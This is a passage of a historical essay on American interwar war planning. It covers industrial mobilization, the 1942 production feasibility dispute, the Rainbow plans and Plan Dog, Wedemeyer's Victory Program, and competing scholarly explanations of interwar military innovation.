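The planners also assumed that the new agencies would replace the existing government departments in this work, which annoyed the departments. They made no provision for a statistical office. They also did not expect to arm allies on a large scale, an odd omission so soon after 1918. The financier Bernard Baruch, who had run the War Industries Board in the First World War, reviewed the 1936 edition and complained that it neglected civilian needs and gave officers too large a role.

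Army staff work on supplies also revealed shortages. In 1936 the General Staff's supply division reported that it could feed, shelter and transport the troops mobilized in the first thirty days. It could not provide them with aircraft, tanks, anti-aircraft guns, heavy machine guns, gas masks, radios or several other items, but it could provide the rest of their equipment.

### The War Resources Board

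In August 1939 Louis Johnson, the Assistant Secretary of War, persuaded Roosevelt to let him appoint a War Resources Board to review the plan. Edward Stettinius of U.S. Steel chaired the board, which had no representatives of workers or farmers. The other members, listed by Time, came from American Telephone & Telegraph, Sears Roebuck, General Motors, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Brookings Institution.

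Louis Johnson announced that in an emergency the board would become a powerful executive agency. The socialist writer Hal Draper (1939) quoted the announcement that month as evidence of a future "War Cabinet" of big business. Labour unions, farm groups and many of Roosevelt's supporters also opposed the plan, and some critics thought its real purpose was to take the country into war.

The board endorsed most of the 1939 plan, but Roosevelt dissolved the board that autumn and kept its report secret. He did not expect Congress to pass the laws the plan required, and he did not want to hand the economy to men whose loyalty he had not tested. His caution about Congress was probably justified. As late as August 1941, with most of Europe under German control, the House of Representatives extended the draft by a single vote.

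### Roosevelt's agencies

When Germany attacked France and the Low Countries in May 1940, Roosevelt revived the National Defense Advisory Commission. A 1916 law allowed him to do this without a vote in Congress. The commission had seven members, no chairman and no power to give orders. William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, advised on production. Roosevelt wanted 50,000 aircraft a year, but nobody told the commission which types to build or how many of each.

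The commission did help persuade Congress to let firms write off the cost of new arms plants against tax over five years. The Senate Finance Committee approved the measure by 11 votes to 10.

In January 1941 Roosevelt set up the Office of Production Management under Knudsen and the union leader Sidney Hillman. It could not overrule the Army, the Navy or the new price control office. In August Roosevelt added a Supply Priorities and Allocations Board to decide who got scarce materials. Its executive director, Donald Nelson of Sears Roebuck, was Knudsen's superior on the board but still his subordinate at the Office of Production Management. Nelson became head of the War Production Board in January 1942.

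| Task | In the plan | What Roosevelt created |
|---|---|---|
| Overall direction | Administrator of War Resources, from M-Day | No effective single head until the Office of War Mobilization, May 1943 |
| Priorities and materials | War Resources Administration | Three successive agencies, ending with the War Production Board |
| Prices | Controls from the start | A separate price office, April 1941 |
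| Labour | Administrator of Labor | Hillman's posts in 1940–41, then the War Manpower Commission, 1942 |
| Buying weapons | Army and Navy | Army and Navy |
| Oil and rubber | No separate agency | A petroleum coordinator in 1941 and a rubber director in 1942 |

The agencies relied at first on priority ratings. Factories used the ratings to decide which orders to fill first, but the ratings did not increase the supply of metal. Every buyer wanted the highest rating, A-1, and so many received it that officials created A-1-A above it. They then divided the top grade into ten steps, from A-1-A to A-1-J, and put an AA grade above those.

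A lower priority rating could leave a programme short of materials. In December 1941 naval ships gained priority over merchant ships for materials. The Maritime Commission, which built the merchant ships, was told to expect 200,000 of the 270,000 tons of steel plate it had requested for March 1942.

Military estimates of raw material needs were often useless. The Army and Navy Munitions Board calculated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war. The real figure was nearly a million tons. Twenty years of planning should have produced better estimates, since planners could calculate the copper needed for each shell without knowing who the enemy would be.

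### The feasibility dispute

In January 1942 Roosevelt called for 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 the next, with similar increases in tanks, guns and ships. Economists at the War Production Board asked whether the country could produce all this. Robert Nathan chaired the Board's Planning Committee, and Simon Kuznets, who had led the development of American national income statistics in the 1930s, headed its research section.

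The planners began by estimating the most the whole economy could produce. The main limit was the number of people who could still be put to work. The planners multiplied this number by the output each extra worker was likely to add, then added the result to current production. They then estimated how much of that total output could go to munitions and war construction.

The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record the figures they had in February 1942:

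| Billions of dollars | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| National output | 105–110 | 120–125 |
| Munitions and war construction judged feasible | 40 | 60 |
| Munitions and war construction in the programme | 52 | 102 |
| Programme as share of output | Nearly half | More than four-fifths |

The 1943 programme was impossible. Soldiers' pay and food would take $10 billion on top of the programme itself. If output reached $120 billion, the two together would leave $8 billion, or about $60 a head, to feed, clothe and house about 135 million people for the year and keep the rest of the economy running.

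Fred Searls, a member of the committee, objected that money was a poor measure because a country could have enough output in dollars and still lack machine tools or a particular alloy. He pointed out that only 65 per cent of the ammunition target was within reach, so building more ammunition plants would waste materials. Nathan agreed that dollars were not wholly satisfactory, but he had no other way to add ships to shells. Both were right, and the item-by-item figures later supported the total. In October, copper was 26 per cent short and aluminium 14 per cent.

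Roosevelt thought that industry would achieve more if he asked for more, and Nelson decided in February to try for the higher 1942 goal. High targets can work when industry has spare capacity, but by that summer there was little left. As well as delaying production, excessive orders could leave supplies mismatched, so that one factory might receive steel for hulls while another waited for the engines. HistoryNet lists the possible results, including aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches. *Full Tide of War*, from the government's history of the war agencies, reports that scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines closed briefly in the summer and autumn of 1942 because materials stopped arriving.

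New factories made the shortages worse. Builders used steel and copper for plants that would never get the materials to run, and in September the committee called unnecessary construction the most significant waste of resources.

Kuznets completed a full analysis in August, and the committee asked for a high-level body to consider strategy and production together. Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply services, replied that the report should be hidden from thoughtful men. Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of the book that took its title from this remark, says the size of the force available for an invasion in 1943 was at stake. The Under Secretary of War and the Navy's head of procurement supported Somervell.

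By October the 1943 programme stood at $97 billion, including work left over from 1942. Kuznets now thought $75 billion was feasible, and he proposed cutting some categories more than others. If aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies kept their $49 billion, all other categories would have to fall from $48 billion to $26 billion.

He also suggested that the services could avoid some embarrassment by keeping their official targets but scheduling production to take three months longer. Somervell had already admitted that the 1942 programme would probably run about three months late.

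The two sides compromised that month, and the services accepted that their targets should not far exceed industry's maximum output. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff reduced the 1943 programme to about $80 billion, cutting the Army's ground equipment the most. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) treats the decision that followed the dispute as a key influence on the size of the wartime forces.

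The War Production Board also changed how it distributed metal. The U.S. Naval Institute's *interrelated methods distribution materials and fabricated parts* (1943) describes the new system, the Controlled Materials Plan, which took full effect in July 1943. Every quarter the board divided the expected supply of steel, copper and aluminium among fourteen agencies, including the Army and the Navy. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed part of it to their suppliers. A firm therefore received the right to the metal it needed along with the order, and a service that ordered too much had to choose which of its own projects to delay.

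The economists were too cautious about the size of the armed forces, where the generals' goal proved achievable, and too optimistic about aircraft. Nelson doubted in 1942 that the country could supply armed forces of 10.8 million, but they grew to more than 11 million and were well equipped. The economists also doubted that industry could build more than 112,000 aircraft in 1943, well below the target. Even in 1944, the peak year, it built only about 96,000, though by then many more of them were heavy bombers.

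The planners of 1930 could not have made this calculation, because Kuznets did not publish his first official estimates of national income until 1934. But the 1936 and 1939 editions came out later and could have included the statistical office that the earlier ones lacked.

### Trial orders and foreign customers

More than 90 per cent of the wartime ordnance contracts that officers negotiated went to firms that planners had surveyed before the war, but this figure may overstate the success of the plant surveys. The country had about 184,000 manufacturing firms, and about a hundred giants received most of the contract money. Any sensible survey would have included those giants, and any wartime buyer would have turned to them anyway.

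The surveys were also easy to overlook. Joanne Johnson, in *The Army Industrial College and Mobilization Planning Between the Wars*, describes M-Day plant assignments that lay forgotten in files, and White House aides who dismissed the plans as "student exercises". A month after Pearl Harbor, Knudsen read car makers a list of weapons and asked who could make them. The journalist Bruce Catton, who worked for Nelson and disliked Knudsen's agency, cited this as proof of failure. It at least suggests that the survey results had not reached the people who most needed them.

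From 1938 Congress allowed the War Department to place "educational orders", small trial contracts that paid manufacturers to work out the tools and methods for a military product. A firm learned more from making a weapon than from filling in a questionnaire. R. Elberton Smith covers these orders in *The Army and Economic Mobilization*, the Army's official history of the subject. In 1939, for example, the gun maker Winchester received an order for 500 of the new M1 rifles. The idea was good, but Congress at first allowed only $2 million a year for it, and large orders replaced the scheme within two years.

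Many of those large orders came from abroad. Gropman credits British and French purchases with helping to lay the foundation for the huge growth of the American aircraft industry. In December 1940 Britain also ordered sixty cargo ships, and American builders opened two new shipyards to build them. The ships' design became the basis of the Liberty ship, of which the United States built thousands.

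Foreign orders almost certainly did more than the trial orders to prepare factories. They were larger, paid for new plant, came from customers who needed the goods immediately, and arrived during the period that M-Day planning had left out. However, they mostly helped the industries that Britain and France wanted to buy from, while the trial orders covered items such as rifles and gas masks that American soldiers would need whatever the Allies bought.

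### Was the plan a dead letter?

The plan failed as a scheme for organising the government. Roosevelt never adopted it, and the United States had no agency with real authority over the others until May 1943, nearly four years after the War Resources Board was created in August 1939. The historian Robert Cuff, whom Gropman quotes, writes that Roosevelt was driven back to the plan's essential form "after years of wasted administrative motion".

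That does not mean Roosevelt should have adopted the plan in 1939. The administrator would have needed laws Congress was unlikely to pass and cooperation from unions the planners had not consulted. Munitions output more than tripled during 1941 under the muddled arrangements. A better plan would have started with measures the President could take without new laws and added others as the danger grew, which is roughly what Roosevelt improvised.

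The plan's provisions for buying weapons lasted longer. Marvin Kreidberg and Merton Henry, in their Army history of mobilization, conclude that the planning was not a total waste, because the services eventually followed its advice on procurement. In July 1940 Congress let them negotiate contracts, as the planners had recommended, although some officers were still inviting competitive bids four months after Pearl Harbor. In the spring of 1942 Nelson left the Army and Navy in charge of their own purchases.

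Paul Koistinen sees more continuity between interwar planning and wartime mobilization, and he is more critical of it. He argues that interwar planning built a partnership between the services and large corporations, and that the two then dominated wartime agencies that only appeared to represent wider interests. Mark Wilson, in *Destructive Creation* (2016), gives more credit to the state, stressing how much government money went into new factories and how closely military buying offices supervised the contractors.

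Koistinen's view fits the distribution of contracts, but it exaggerates how well officers and businessmen got along before the war. Officers had founded the Industrial College partly to keep businessmen from running war production, and many businessmen avoided military orders until 1941 because they feared being left with idle plants. Wilson better explains what the planners contributed by emphasizing the buying offices, which existed in peacetime, knew many of their suppliers and could grow from 1940 without waiting for M-Day.

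## Revising the plans when the likely war changed: Rainbow, 1934–41

Until 1938 almost every American war plan described a war against one country, with no allies on either side. By late 1937 such a war was becoming unlikely. Japan had invaded China, and Italy had joined Germany and Japan in the Anti-Comintern Pact, so a war with one of them might bring in the others. That November, according to Morton's *Germany First*, the Joint Board told its planners that the existing Orange plan was "unsound in general" and "wholly inapplicable to present conditions". The next version, in February 1938, was the first to allow for trouble in the Atlantic at the same time.

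The Navy also sent its head of war planning, Captain Royal Ingersoll, to London in December 1937 for informal talks. British officers worried that a war with Germany and Italy would leave them few ships for the Far East. The American fleet could fill that gap while the Royal Navy guarded the Atlantic.

### Coalition wars at the Army War College

Students at the Army War College in Washington had been working on wars between coalitions for several years. The college taught planning through practice, and *Eisenhower and the Interwar AWC* describes how students in the 1927–28 course spent the last part of the year writing a complete war plan. In 1932 Douglas MacArthur, the Army's Chief of Staff, dissatisfied with the "wooden and unimaginative" color plans, sent his chief war planner, George Simonds, to run the college. From 1934 its students took a course called "Participation with Allies".

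The historian Henry Gole found the students' work in 25 footlockers of course papers. *Rainbow* (Abrahamson, 2005), a review of Gole's book *The Road to Rainbow*, lists some of the problems they studied. These included whether the United States should defeat Germany before Japan, what it should do if Germany quickly beat France and began bombing Britain, and whether the Soviet Union and China could fight for long without outside help. In one scenario, Germany tried to seize Brazil as a base.

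Gole's evidence corrects the Army's official historians, who had dated serious planning for coalition war from 1939. He also shows that the students' work reached the War Plans Division, whose eleven overworked officers knew of the studies, helped with them and took in graduates of the college. It is less clear that the division needed the students to raise these problems, because its own Red-Orange studies had already dealt with a war in two oceans.

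### Five plans for five situations

After the Munich crisis of September 1938, the Joint Board asked its planners what the United States should do if Germany, Italy and Japan all threatened it at once. Nearly six months later, in April 1939, they advised standing on the defensive in the Pacific and protecting the Western Hemisphere first. They thought Germany and Italy would act in the hemisphere only if Britain and France stayed neutral or lost.

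The planners did not know whether the United States would have allies. Only the President could settle that, and he had not. They therefore proposed a separate plan for each likely situation, and in June 1939 the Board defined five Rainbow plans. In all five, the United States faced a coalition of Germany, Italy and Japan.

| Plan | Major allies | Enemy to attack first | Main theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
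| Rainbow 1 | None | None until the Americas were safe | The Americas as far as 10° south |
| Rainbow 2 | Britain and France | Japan | The Pacific, with a limited part in Europe |
| Rainbow 3 | None | Japan | The western Pacific |
| Rainbow 4 | None | None until the Americas were safe | All of the Americas and, if necessary, the eastern Atlantic |
| Rainbow 5 | Britain and France | Germany and Italy | Europe or Africa |

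With five plans, the staff no longer had to rely on one forecast, but it was too small to write them all at once. It finished Rainbow 1, the basis for the others, in August 1939. In April 1940 the Board ranked the rest, putting Rainbow 2 and Rainbow 3 ahead of Rainbow 5, and Rainbow 4 last. Within weeks Rainbow 4 had become the most urgent. Rainbow 5 later became the plan for the actual war.

### The summer of 1940

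By the time Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, Army planners had written four drafts of Rainbow 2. The plan assumed that the British and French navies would hold the Atlantic while the American fleet crossed the Pacific. The fall of France invalidated this assumption and removed one of the two main allies on which both Rainbow 2 and Rainbow 5 relied.

The planners dropped Rainbow 2 and Rainbow 3 and finished Rainbow 4 by the end of May. They had to change that plan too, because in 1939 they had treated Britain and France as neutral. Now they expected both to be beaten and feared that Germany would get their fleets. They calculated that Germany could then attack the Western Hemisphere within six months, about as long as the United States needed to mobilize.

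Roosevelt was more hopeful. On 13 June he gave the heads of Army and Navy intelligence a list of assumptions about the coming autumn and winter and asked whether they were reasonable. *German Victories and American Plans*, a chapter of the Army's official history, records his list and the senior joint planners' reply.

| Roosevelt's assumption | Planners' reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Britain would be intact | Doubtful that it would still be fighting | It was still fighting |
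| France would resist, perhaps from North Africa | Unlikely | Its government signed an armistice |
| The Allied fleets would probably have lost the eastern Mediterranean | They were more likely to hold the eastern end than the western | Britain held positions at both ends |
| The Soviet Union and Japan would stay out | They might attack together in the Far East | Both stayed out |
| American naval and air forces would be in the war | Unwise, because the country was not ready | The United States stayed out |

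The planners did better than Roosevelt on three of the five points, but he was right that Britain would survive, and American strategy depended mainly on that.

On 17 June Brigadier General George Strong, head of the Army's War Plans Division, recommended promising the Allies no more weapons. The Army was especially unhappy about giving up 500 field guns. Major Walter Bedell Smith of the General Staff warned the White House that if the United States then had to mobilize and ran short of artillery, everyone involved might be found "hanging from a lamp-post".

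Roosevelt rejected the planners' advice to stop sending weapons. They were preparing for the worst, which is normally prudent, but keeping the weapons at home would have made a British defeat more likely. In August he sent Strong and two other senior officers to London to see for themselves. Strong and Delos Emmons, an Air Corps general, came back impressed, and by late September the Army staff thought Britain could hold out for at least six more months.

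### Plan Dog

Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, began the next revision on 4 November 1940, the day before the presidential election. In a memorandum to the Secretary of the Navy, he described four possible strategies:

- **A.** Defend the Western Hemisphere and stay secure in both oceans.
- **B.** Attack Japan and stay on the defensive in the Atlantic.
- **C.** Send as much help as possible to allies in both Europe and the Far East.
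- **D.** Prepare for a strong offensive across the Atlantic as Britain's ally, and stay on the defensive in the Pacific.

Stark recommended option D if the United States entered the war and option A until then. "Dog" was the military code word for the letter D, so the memorandum became known as Plan Dog.

He started from the danger of a British defeat, which would expose the Americas to attack and damage the foreign trade that helped pay for American arms. He argued that Britain had too few men to beat Germany alone. Blockade and bombing might not be enough, so an army would have to land in Europe, and much of it would have to be American. A war with Japan would draw ships and men away, and even a limited one might grow, partly because the public would become impatient.

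Marshall had suggested much the same strategy in June. But it mattered that the proposal came from Admiral Stark, since the Navy had insisted for years on an offensive against Japan and would have to give it up. The Army accepted his memorandum with only minor comments. Stark was right that defeating Germany would require a large invasion, though the only place he specifically suggested for a landing was Spain and Portugal.

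American planners were less successful in judging Japan. *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism*, a paper on American intelligence, quotes a December 1940 study's conclusion that Japan was more likely to try to get what it wanted in South-East Asia without a war. In January 1941 Roosevelt put the chance of Germany and Japan acting together against the United States at one in five. Eleven months later, both were at war with the United States. One event cannot prove these odds wrong, but a one-in-five chance of a two-ocean war was high enough to justify planning for it.

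### The staff talks and Rainbow 5

British and American officers met secretly in Washington from 29 January to 29 March 1941. General Embick, who had called an early dash to Manila an act of madness, led the American delegation. The two sides quickly agreed to defeat Germany first but disagreed about Singapore. The British wanted the United States to send four heavy cruisers, an aircraft carrier, aircraft and submarines there.

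The British delegates admitted that they did not need Singapore to protect Australia and New Zealand. According to *British-American Plans*, also from the Army's official history, they valued it as a symbol of British power and as a way back into the South China Sea. They doubted they could ever return if they lost it. The American Army delegates privately called the proposal to send American ships there "a strategic error of incalculable magnitude", and the American side refused. The ships would probably not have saved Singapore, since Japan took it with an army that came overland. The British returned in September 1945, after Japan had surrendered.

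The delegates' final report, ABC-1, named the Atlantic and Europe as the decisive theatre. It called for a blockade, a bombing campaign, the early defeat of Italy and finally an invasion to destroy the German army. In the Pacific, the American fleet would make limited attacks to draw Japanese forces away from Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. A separate agreement gave Britain all the aircraft from new American factories until the United States entered the war.

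American planners turned ABC-1 into a new Rainbow 5 in about a month, and the Joint Board approved the new plan on 14 May. Roosevelt read both documents but approved neither, apparently because the British government had not yet accepted ABC-1. He asked for them to be returned to him if war came. Marshall reasoned that the Army could go ahead with the plan because the President had not disapproved it.

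Rainbow 5 was in force when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and the United States kept to the plan's main priority. But the Americans soon went beyond its defensive strategy in the Pacific. Marines landed on Guadalcanal in August 1942, 22 months before the invasion of Normandy.

### The Victory Program as a forecast

Rainbow 5 set out what American forces should do, but manufacturers needed to know how many weapons to make. In April 1941 Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, asked for a decision on the production needed for victory. *The Victory Program*, a chapter of Mark Watson's official history, describes the weeks of delay after his request. Marshall ordered an estimate in May, and on 9 July Roosevelt demanded one from both services.

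Major Albert Wedemeyer of the War Plans Division wrote the Army's part, which was ready in September. He assumed the United States would fight under Rainbow 5 and could not be ready for large operations before July 1943. The table compares his estimate with the results given in *Assessments*, a chapter of Charles Kirkpatrick's book on the plan. The division types listed account for only 197 of the 215 divisions Wedemeyer planned.

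| | Estimate, 1941 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the Army, including its air forces | 8,795,658 | 8,157,386 in March 1945 |
| All divisions | 215 | 90 |
| Armoured | 61 | 16 |
| Mechanized | 61 | 0 |
| Infantry | 54 | 66 |
| Airborne, mountain and cavalry | 21 | 8 |

The estimate of total manpower was 8 per cent too high, but Wedemeyer planned more than twice as many divisions as the Army raised. This was mainly because he used a ratio from the First World War, allowing 15,000 men to supply and support each division of 15,000. The real figure was about 45,000. By the 1940s the Army had one vehicle for every four or so soldiers, compared with one for every 37 in the earlier war, and it needed far more mechanics and drivers.

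215 divisions × 30,000 men = 6.45 million men

6.45 million men ÷ 60,000 men = about 107 divisions

The ratio alone therefore explains most of the gap. It did not affect the estimate of total manpower, because Wedemeyer started from the number of men the country could spare. Kirkpatrick points out that the Army then chose a way of fighting that fit this limit, so the close match is less impressive as a forecast than it looks.

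The shortage of armoured divisions had other causes. The United States sent about 7,000 tanks to the Soviet Union alone, and mechanized divisions took up too much space on ships. The Army staff later calculated that American aid had equipped the equivalent of 101 divisions in allied armies, which brings the total to 191 with the Army's own 90. If taken as a forecast of how many divisions American factories would have to equip, Wedemeyer's 215 was only about an eighth too high.

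Some of his other errors also offset one another. He made no provision for replacing casualties, but he planned far more anti-aircraft and tank destroyer units than the Army needed. In 1944, commanders in Europe used men from these units to fill gaps in the infantry. He also expected the Soviet Union to be beaten, but it survived and fought most of the German army, so the United States could win with 90 divisions.

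This was luck, and the margin was small. During the Battle of the Bulge in the winter of 1944–45, the Army took in about 53,000 recruits a month but lost 90,000 men a month in Europe. By May 1945 it had committed every division and had no strategic reserve. By contrast, the main errors in the British forecasts of bombing casualties were all in the same direction and multiplied one another.

Wedemeyer's estimate was still accurate enough for industry to start building production lines on the right scale, which was its first purpose. His timing was also good, because the Army reached 90 divisions in August 1943, a month later than he had estimated.

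### How much the earlier planning helped

Rainbow 3 was almost the same as War Plan Orange. Under Rainbow 5 the fleet would still guard the line from Alaska through Hawaii to Panama, and the planners still accepted that the Philippines would probably fall. The argument for fighting first in the Atlantic came from Red-Orange. The staff had also learned to write down its assumptions at the start of each plan, so when France fell, officers could see which plans no longer applied.

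Abrahamson thinks Gole has explained how the services produced the Rainbow plans so quickly. In a reading guide, the Alexander Hamilton Society goes further and credits this contingency planning with speeding up mobilization. The case that it sped up the writing of the plans is good, since the staff finished Rainbow 4 within weeks of ranking it last, and Rainbow 5 about a month after the talks with the British. The case for faster mobilization is weaker, because Congress voted for conscription in response to the fall of France, and British and French orders did much to expand the factories.

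The dates of the revisions also suggest that events mattered more than foresight. Students were planning coalition wars in 1934, but the Joint Board did not order an official study of one until November 1938, after Munich. Work on Rainbow 2 ended only when France fell, and Plan Dog was possible only because Britain survived.

Roosevelt kept weapons going to Britain against military advice, and without a fighting Britain there would have been no Atlantic strategy to plan. But his officers worked out which ocean should take priority. At a meeting on 16 January 1941 he avoided committing himself. Ten days later he approved, with minor wording changes, their statement that in a war the main effort should be in the Atlantic.

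Without the earlier studies, the planners would probably have reached the same conclusion, but it might have taken them several months longer. The case for dealing with Germany first rested largely on geography and industrial strength. The United States and Britain completed ABC-1 only eight months before Pearl Harbor, so such a delay could have left them to settle their strategy after the attack, when many Americans wanted to fight Japan first.

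## Explaining why some planning paid off

American carriers and German armour did better in the war than French doctrine or the pre-war theory of bombing. Political scientists and historians have compared these cases for decades because several countries worked with the same new weapons at the same time. Their explanations differ mainly over who or what makes an armed force change in peacetime.

### Ministers or admirals

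In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Posen tests two theories on interwar France, Britain and Germany. According to organization theory, a military service protects its routines and independence, so it seldom changes much unless outsiders intervene. According to balance-of-power theory, governments respond to threats, and politicians look harder at their officers' plans as danger grows. Posen finds the second theory more useful. Ministers rarely know enough to write a doctrine themselves, so in his account they work through a military maverick, whom *Small Wars Journal* (2025) describes as a professional who agrees that change is necessary and can develop the new ideas.

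British air defence fits this account best. As the German threat grew, Inskip and the Cabinet put spending on fighters ahead of matching Germany's bombers, against the Air Staff's wishes. They also had Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, who knew how to use the money.

The account is less convincing for German armour. Hitler paid for the panzer divisions, but the army had developed most of the ideas behind them before he took power, and Guderian was much less of an outsider than he later claimed. France had a clear threat, a maverick in de Gaulle, and a politician, Paul Reynaud, who argued for de Gaulle's armoured corps in parliament in 1935, but the army still did not adopt the scheme. Fear of Germany helps explain why France planned to defend itself and wait for British help, but not why its army chose such a slow way of fighting.

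In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Rosen looks for the explanation inside the services instead. He argues that peacetime innovation begins when respected senior officers see that the strategic situation has changed and form a new idea of how to win. They turn the idea into tasks that officers can practise, then make sure that young officers who master those tasks can be promoted. The last step is slow, because a lieutenant needs twenty years or more to become an admiral.

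American carriers fit Rosen's account well. Moffett had commanded a battleship before he took over the Bureau of Aeronautics, so other officers could not dismiss him as an enthusiast. In 1926 Congress reserved the command of carriers for officers qualified in aviation, which gave ambitious captains a reason to qualify. Ernest King learned to fly at 48 and William Halsey at 52. The law counts slightly against Rosen's finding that civilian leaders had little influence on innovation, although Moffett had lobbied for the law.

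Strategic bombing is a bigger problem for Rosen's argument. The US Air Corps gave its bomber officers senior support, good careers and a school where, according to Murray, several of the country's wartime air commanders taught. The school taught that bombers did not need escorts. Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics there and disagreed, left the Air Corps in 1937, partly because of poor health. A service can promote officers for mastering the wrong idea, and the idea becomes harder to challenge as it promotes more of them.

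Rosen wrote that he had searched hard for clear cases of bad innovation in the American forces and found none. He treated their mistakes as failures to innovate. On that view, the Air Corps' error was failing to develop an escort fighter. But almost any bad innovation can be redescribed as a failure to innovate.

### Culture and conscripts

Kier (1997), in *Imagining War*, argues that each armed force has its own culture, a set of shared beliefs about what its soldiers can do and how it should fight. This culture shapes how the force responds to limits set by politicians, such as the length of conscription. She rejects the common view that armed forces naturally prefer to attack.

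France is her strongest case. When parliament cut military service to one year in 1928, French officers concluded that one-year conscripts could manage only a slow, tightly controlled battle, although the law did not require that conclusion. German officers, under the harsher limits of the Versailles treaty, chose mobility instead. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the treaty also made German soldiers serve for twelve years, and long-serving professionals are much easier to train for independent action.

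Porch argues in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* that the French and British armies failed to carry out their doctrines effectively, and that the doctrines themselves did not cause the defeat. He is right about the largest French mistake, since Gamelin was not following any manual when he sent his best reserve to the Netherlands. But Flavigny was following the 1921 manual at Sedan. Doctrine and execution both failed there, and the two failures are hard to separate.

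Culture is less useful for explaining American carriers, because most senior officers still believed in the battleship while they built the carrier force. One could argue that the Navy also had a culture of gaming and experiment, but a historian who knows the result can find a culture to match it, given enough freedom to choose which beliefs count.

### A definite problem and honest tests

Murray and Allan Millett, a historian of the Marine Corps, directed large comparative studies of how armed forces prepared for the war. In his lectures, Murray concludes that education, experiment and leadership mattered most, and that money and technology only made change possible. He also thinks it helped to have a particular enemy in mind.

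A result from Newport shows how these conditions worked together. Players found that carriers attack in pulses, because their aircraft leave together and then have to return, refuel and rearm. A fleet in a gun battle, by contrast, fires more or less continuously and can shift its fire to another ship when the first one sinks. The strength of each pulse depends on how many aircraft the carrier can launch at once. In a game late in 1923, the American side sent 200 aircraft from its five carriers and damaged the enemy's carriers and one of its battleships. At the time, the Navy did not have a carrier ready for operations. Reeves's experiments aboard *Langley* followed from these games.

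The other cases show that some of Murray's conditions are not enough on their own. The Air Corps took education seriously, but it planned against a generic enemy and had no realistic way to test its theory. France had the most definite problem, a German invasion across terrain its officers knew well, but its generals failed to act on the most important test, Prételat's 1938 exercise.

Honest testing therefore separates the four cases better than anything else on Murray's list. We can judge a test's honesty without relying on who later won, because how officers responded to bad news was already observable before the war. American umpires ruled *Saratoga* sunk straight after its success at Panama in 1929, while the Air Ministry kept its plans for attacking Germany although it knew how often its crews got lost.

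A review on the publisher's page for Rosen's book reports a finding that innovation had little to do with better intelligence about future enemies. This seems to contradict Murray, but both can be right. American officers knew very little about Japanese torpedoes or carrier tactics, but they knew the width of the Pacific without needing intelligence on Japan.

### When innovation makes a force weaker

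These scholars mostly try to explain successful changes. Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, argues that innovation can also reduce fighting power, especially when a state has taken on more commitments than it has the resources to meet. Its armed forces then need something that promises to do more with less, so they give up methods that work before they have good evidence for the replacement.

His example, which Tuck (2023) summarises, is British armour. Kuo argues that the British were in some ways more radical than the Germans. They expected formations made up almost entirely of tanks to win battles with little help, while the Germans added tanks to the infantry and artillery methods they already had. In popular accounts, by contrast, conservative British generals ignored the tank and lost to Germans who understood it.

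In North Africa, British tanks repeatedly went looking for German tanks and ran into hidden anti-tank guns. Artillery could have shelled the guns, but British gunners had little practice in supporting fast-moving tanks. The British began Operation Crusader in November 1941 with far more tanks than their opponents, and they eventually won, but they lost tanks at a very high rate.

The British army did better from July 1942, when it returned to older ways of combining infantry and artillery. That October, at the Second Battle of El Alamein, General Bernard Montgomery fought a carefully rehearsed battle in stages, much like those of 1918. He told his medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties, and the army suffered 13,110.

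Alamein alone does not prove Kuo's point, because Montgomery also had many more men, guns and modern tanks than the enemy. Crusader is better evidence, since the British had superior numbers there too and used them badly. Alamein also complicates the usual verdict on France, because Montgomery's attack had much in common with the French methodical battle. He had two months to prepare it and faced an enemy too short of fuel to manoeuvre much, whereas the French had to improvise within days.

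In the 1920s the US Navy had a small budget and a promise to defend the Philippines that it could not keep, but it avoided the kind of gamble Kuo warns against by keeping its battleships while it tested carriers. The carriers' success therefore does not contradict his argument.

In an earlier article, *Military Innovation and Technological Determinism* (2020), Kuo also questions whether a new weapon has one correct use that every competent force will discover. In *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, van Tol (1997) asks why the US Navy changed to carriers more successfully than the Royal Navy. Kuo's objection is reasonable for the armoured British carriers, but it does not justify how few modern aircraft they carried.

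### The four cases side by side

| Explanation | US carriers | German armour | French doctrine | Strategic bombing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and civilian intervention (Posen) | Against: much of the progress came in the calm 1920s | Partly: Hitler paid, but the ideas were older | Partly: explains the choice of defence, not the slow methods | Partly: ministers favoured fighters, but left bomber doctrine alone |
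| Senior officers and careers (Rosen) | Strong | Partly: senior officers supported it, with little need to overcome opposition | Partly: Gamelin discouraged debate, but the cavalry still modernised | Explains why airmen adopted the theory, not why it was wrong |
| Organizational culture (Kier) | Weak: most admirals still preferred battleships | Good: tanks suited an army that believed in attack | Strong | Plausible, but hard to test |
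| Definite problem, honest tests, education (Murray and Millett) | Strong | Strong for battles, but officers neglected supply | Good on testing; against on the definite problem | Strong for the United States; Britain did have a definite enemy by the mid-1930s |
| Harmful innovation (Kuo) | Fits: the Navy kept its older ships | Fits: tanks joined existing methods | Says little, because the army changed too slowly | Partly: airmen trusted an unproven method that promised cheap victory |

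No single explanation covers all four cases, partly because the explanations answer different questions. Posen, Rosen and Kier better explain why a force chose its methods. Murray and Kuo say more about whether those methods were likely to work, which matters more for judging a plan. American bomber doctrine was new, well organised and popular with the officers who would use it, but failed over Schweinfurt.

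### Limits of the comparison

Four cases are too few to decide between five explanations. The US Navy had a likely enemy, respected senior supporters, a clear path to promotion, good schools and frequent exercises all at once, so we can't tell whether its carriers would still have succeeded if one of these had been missing. The cases also influenced one another, since the Americans copied the British experiment with armour and everyone watched the first British carriers.

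Scholars chose most of these cases because they already knew the outcomes. To test whether an open path to promotion leads to good doctrine, they would need to look at every service that opened one, including those that promoted people for bad ideas. Tuck quotes the historian Michael Neiberg's complaint that much military history sets out to explain why the winners won.

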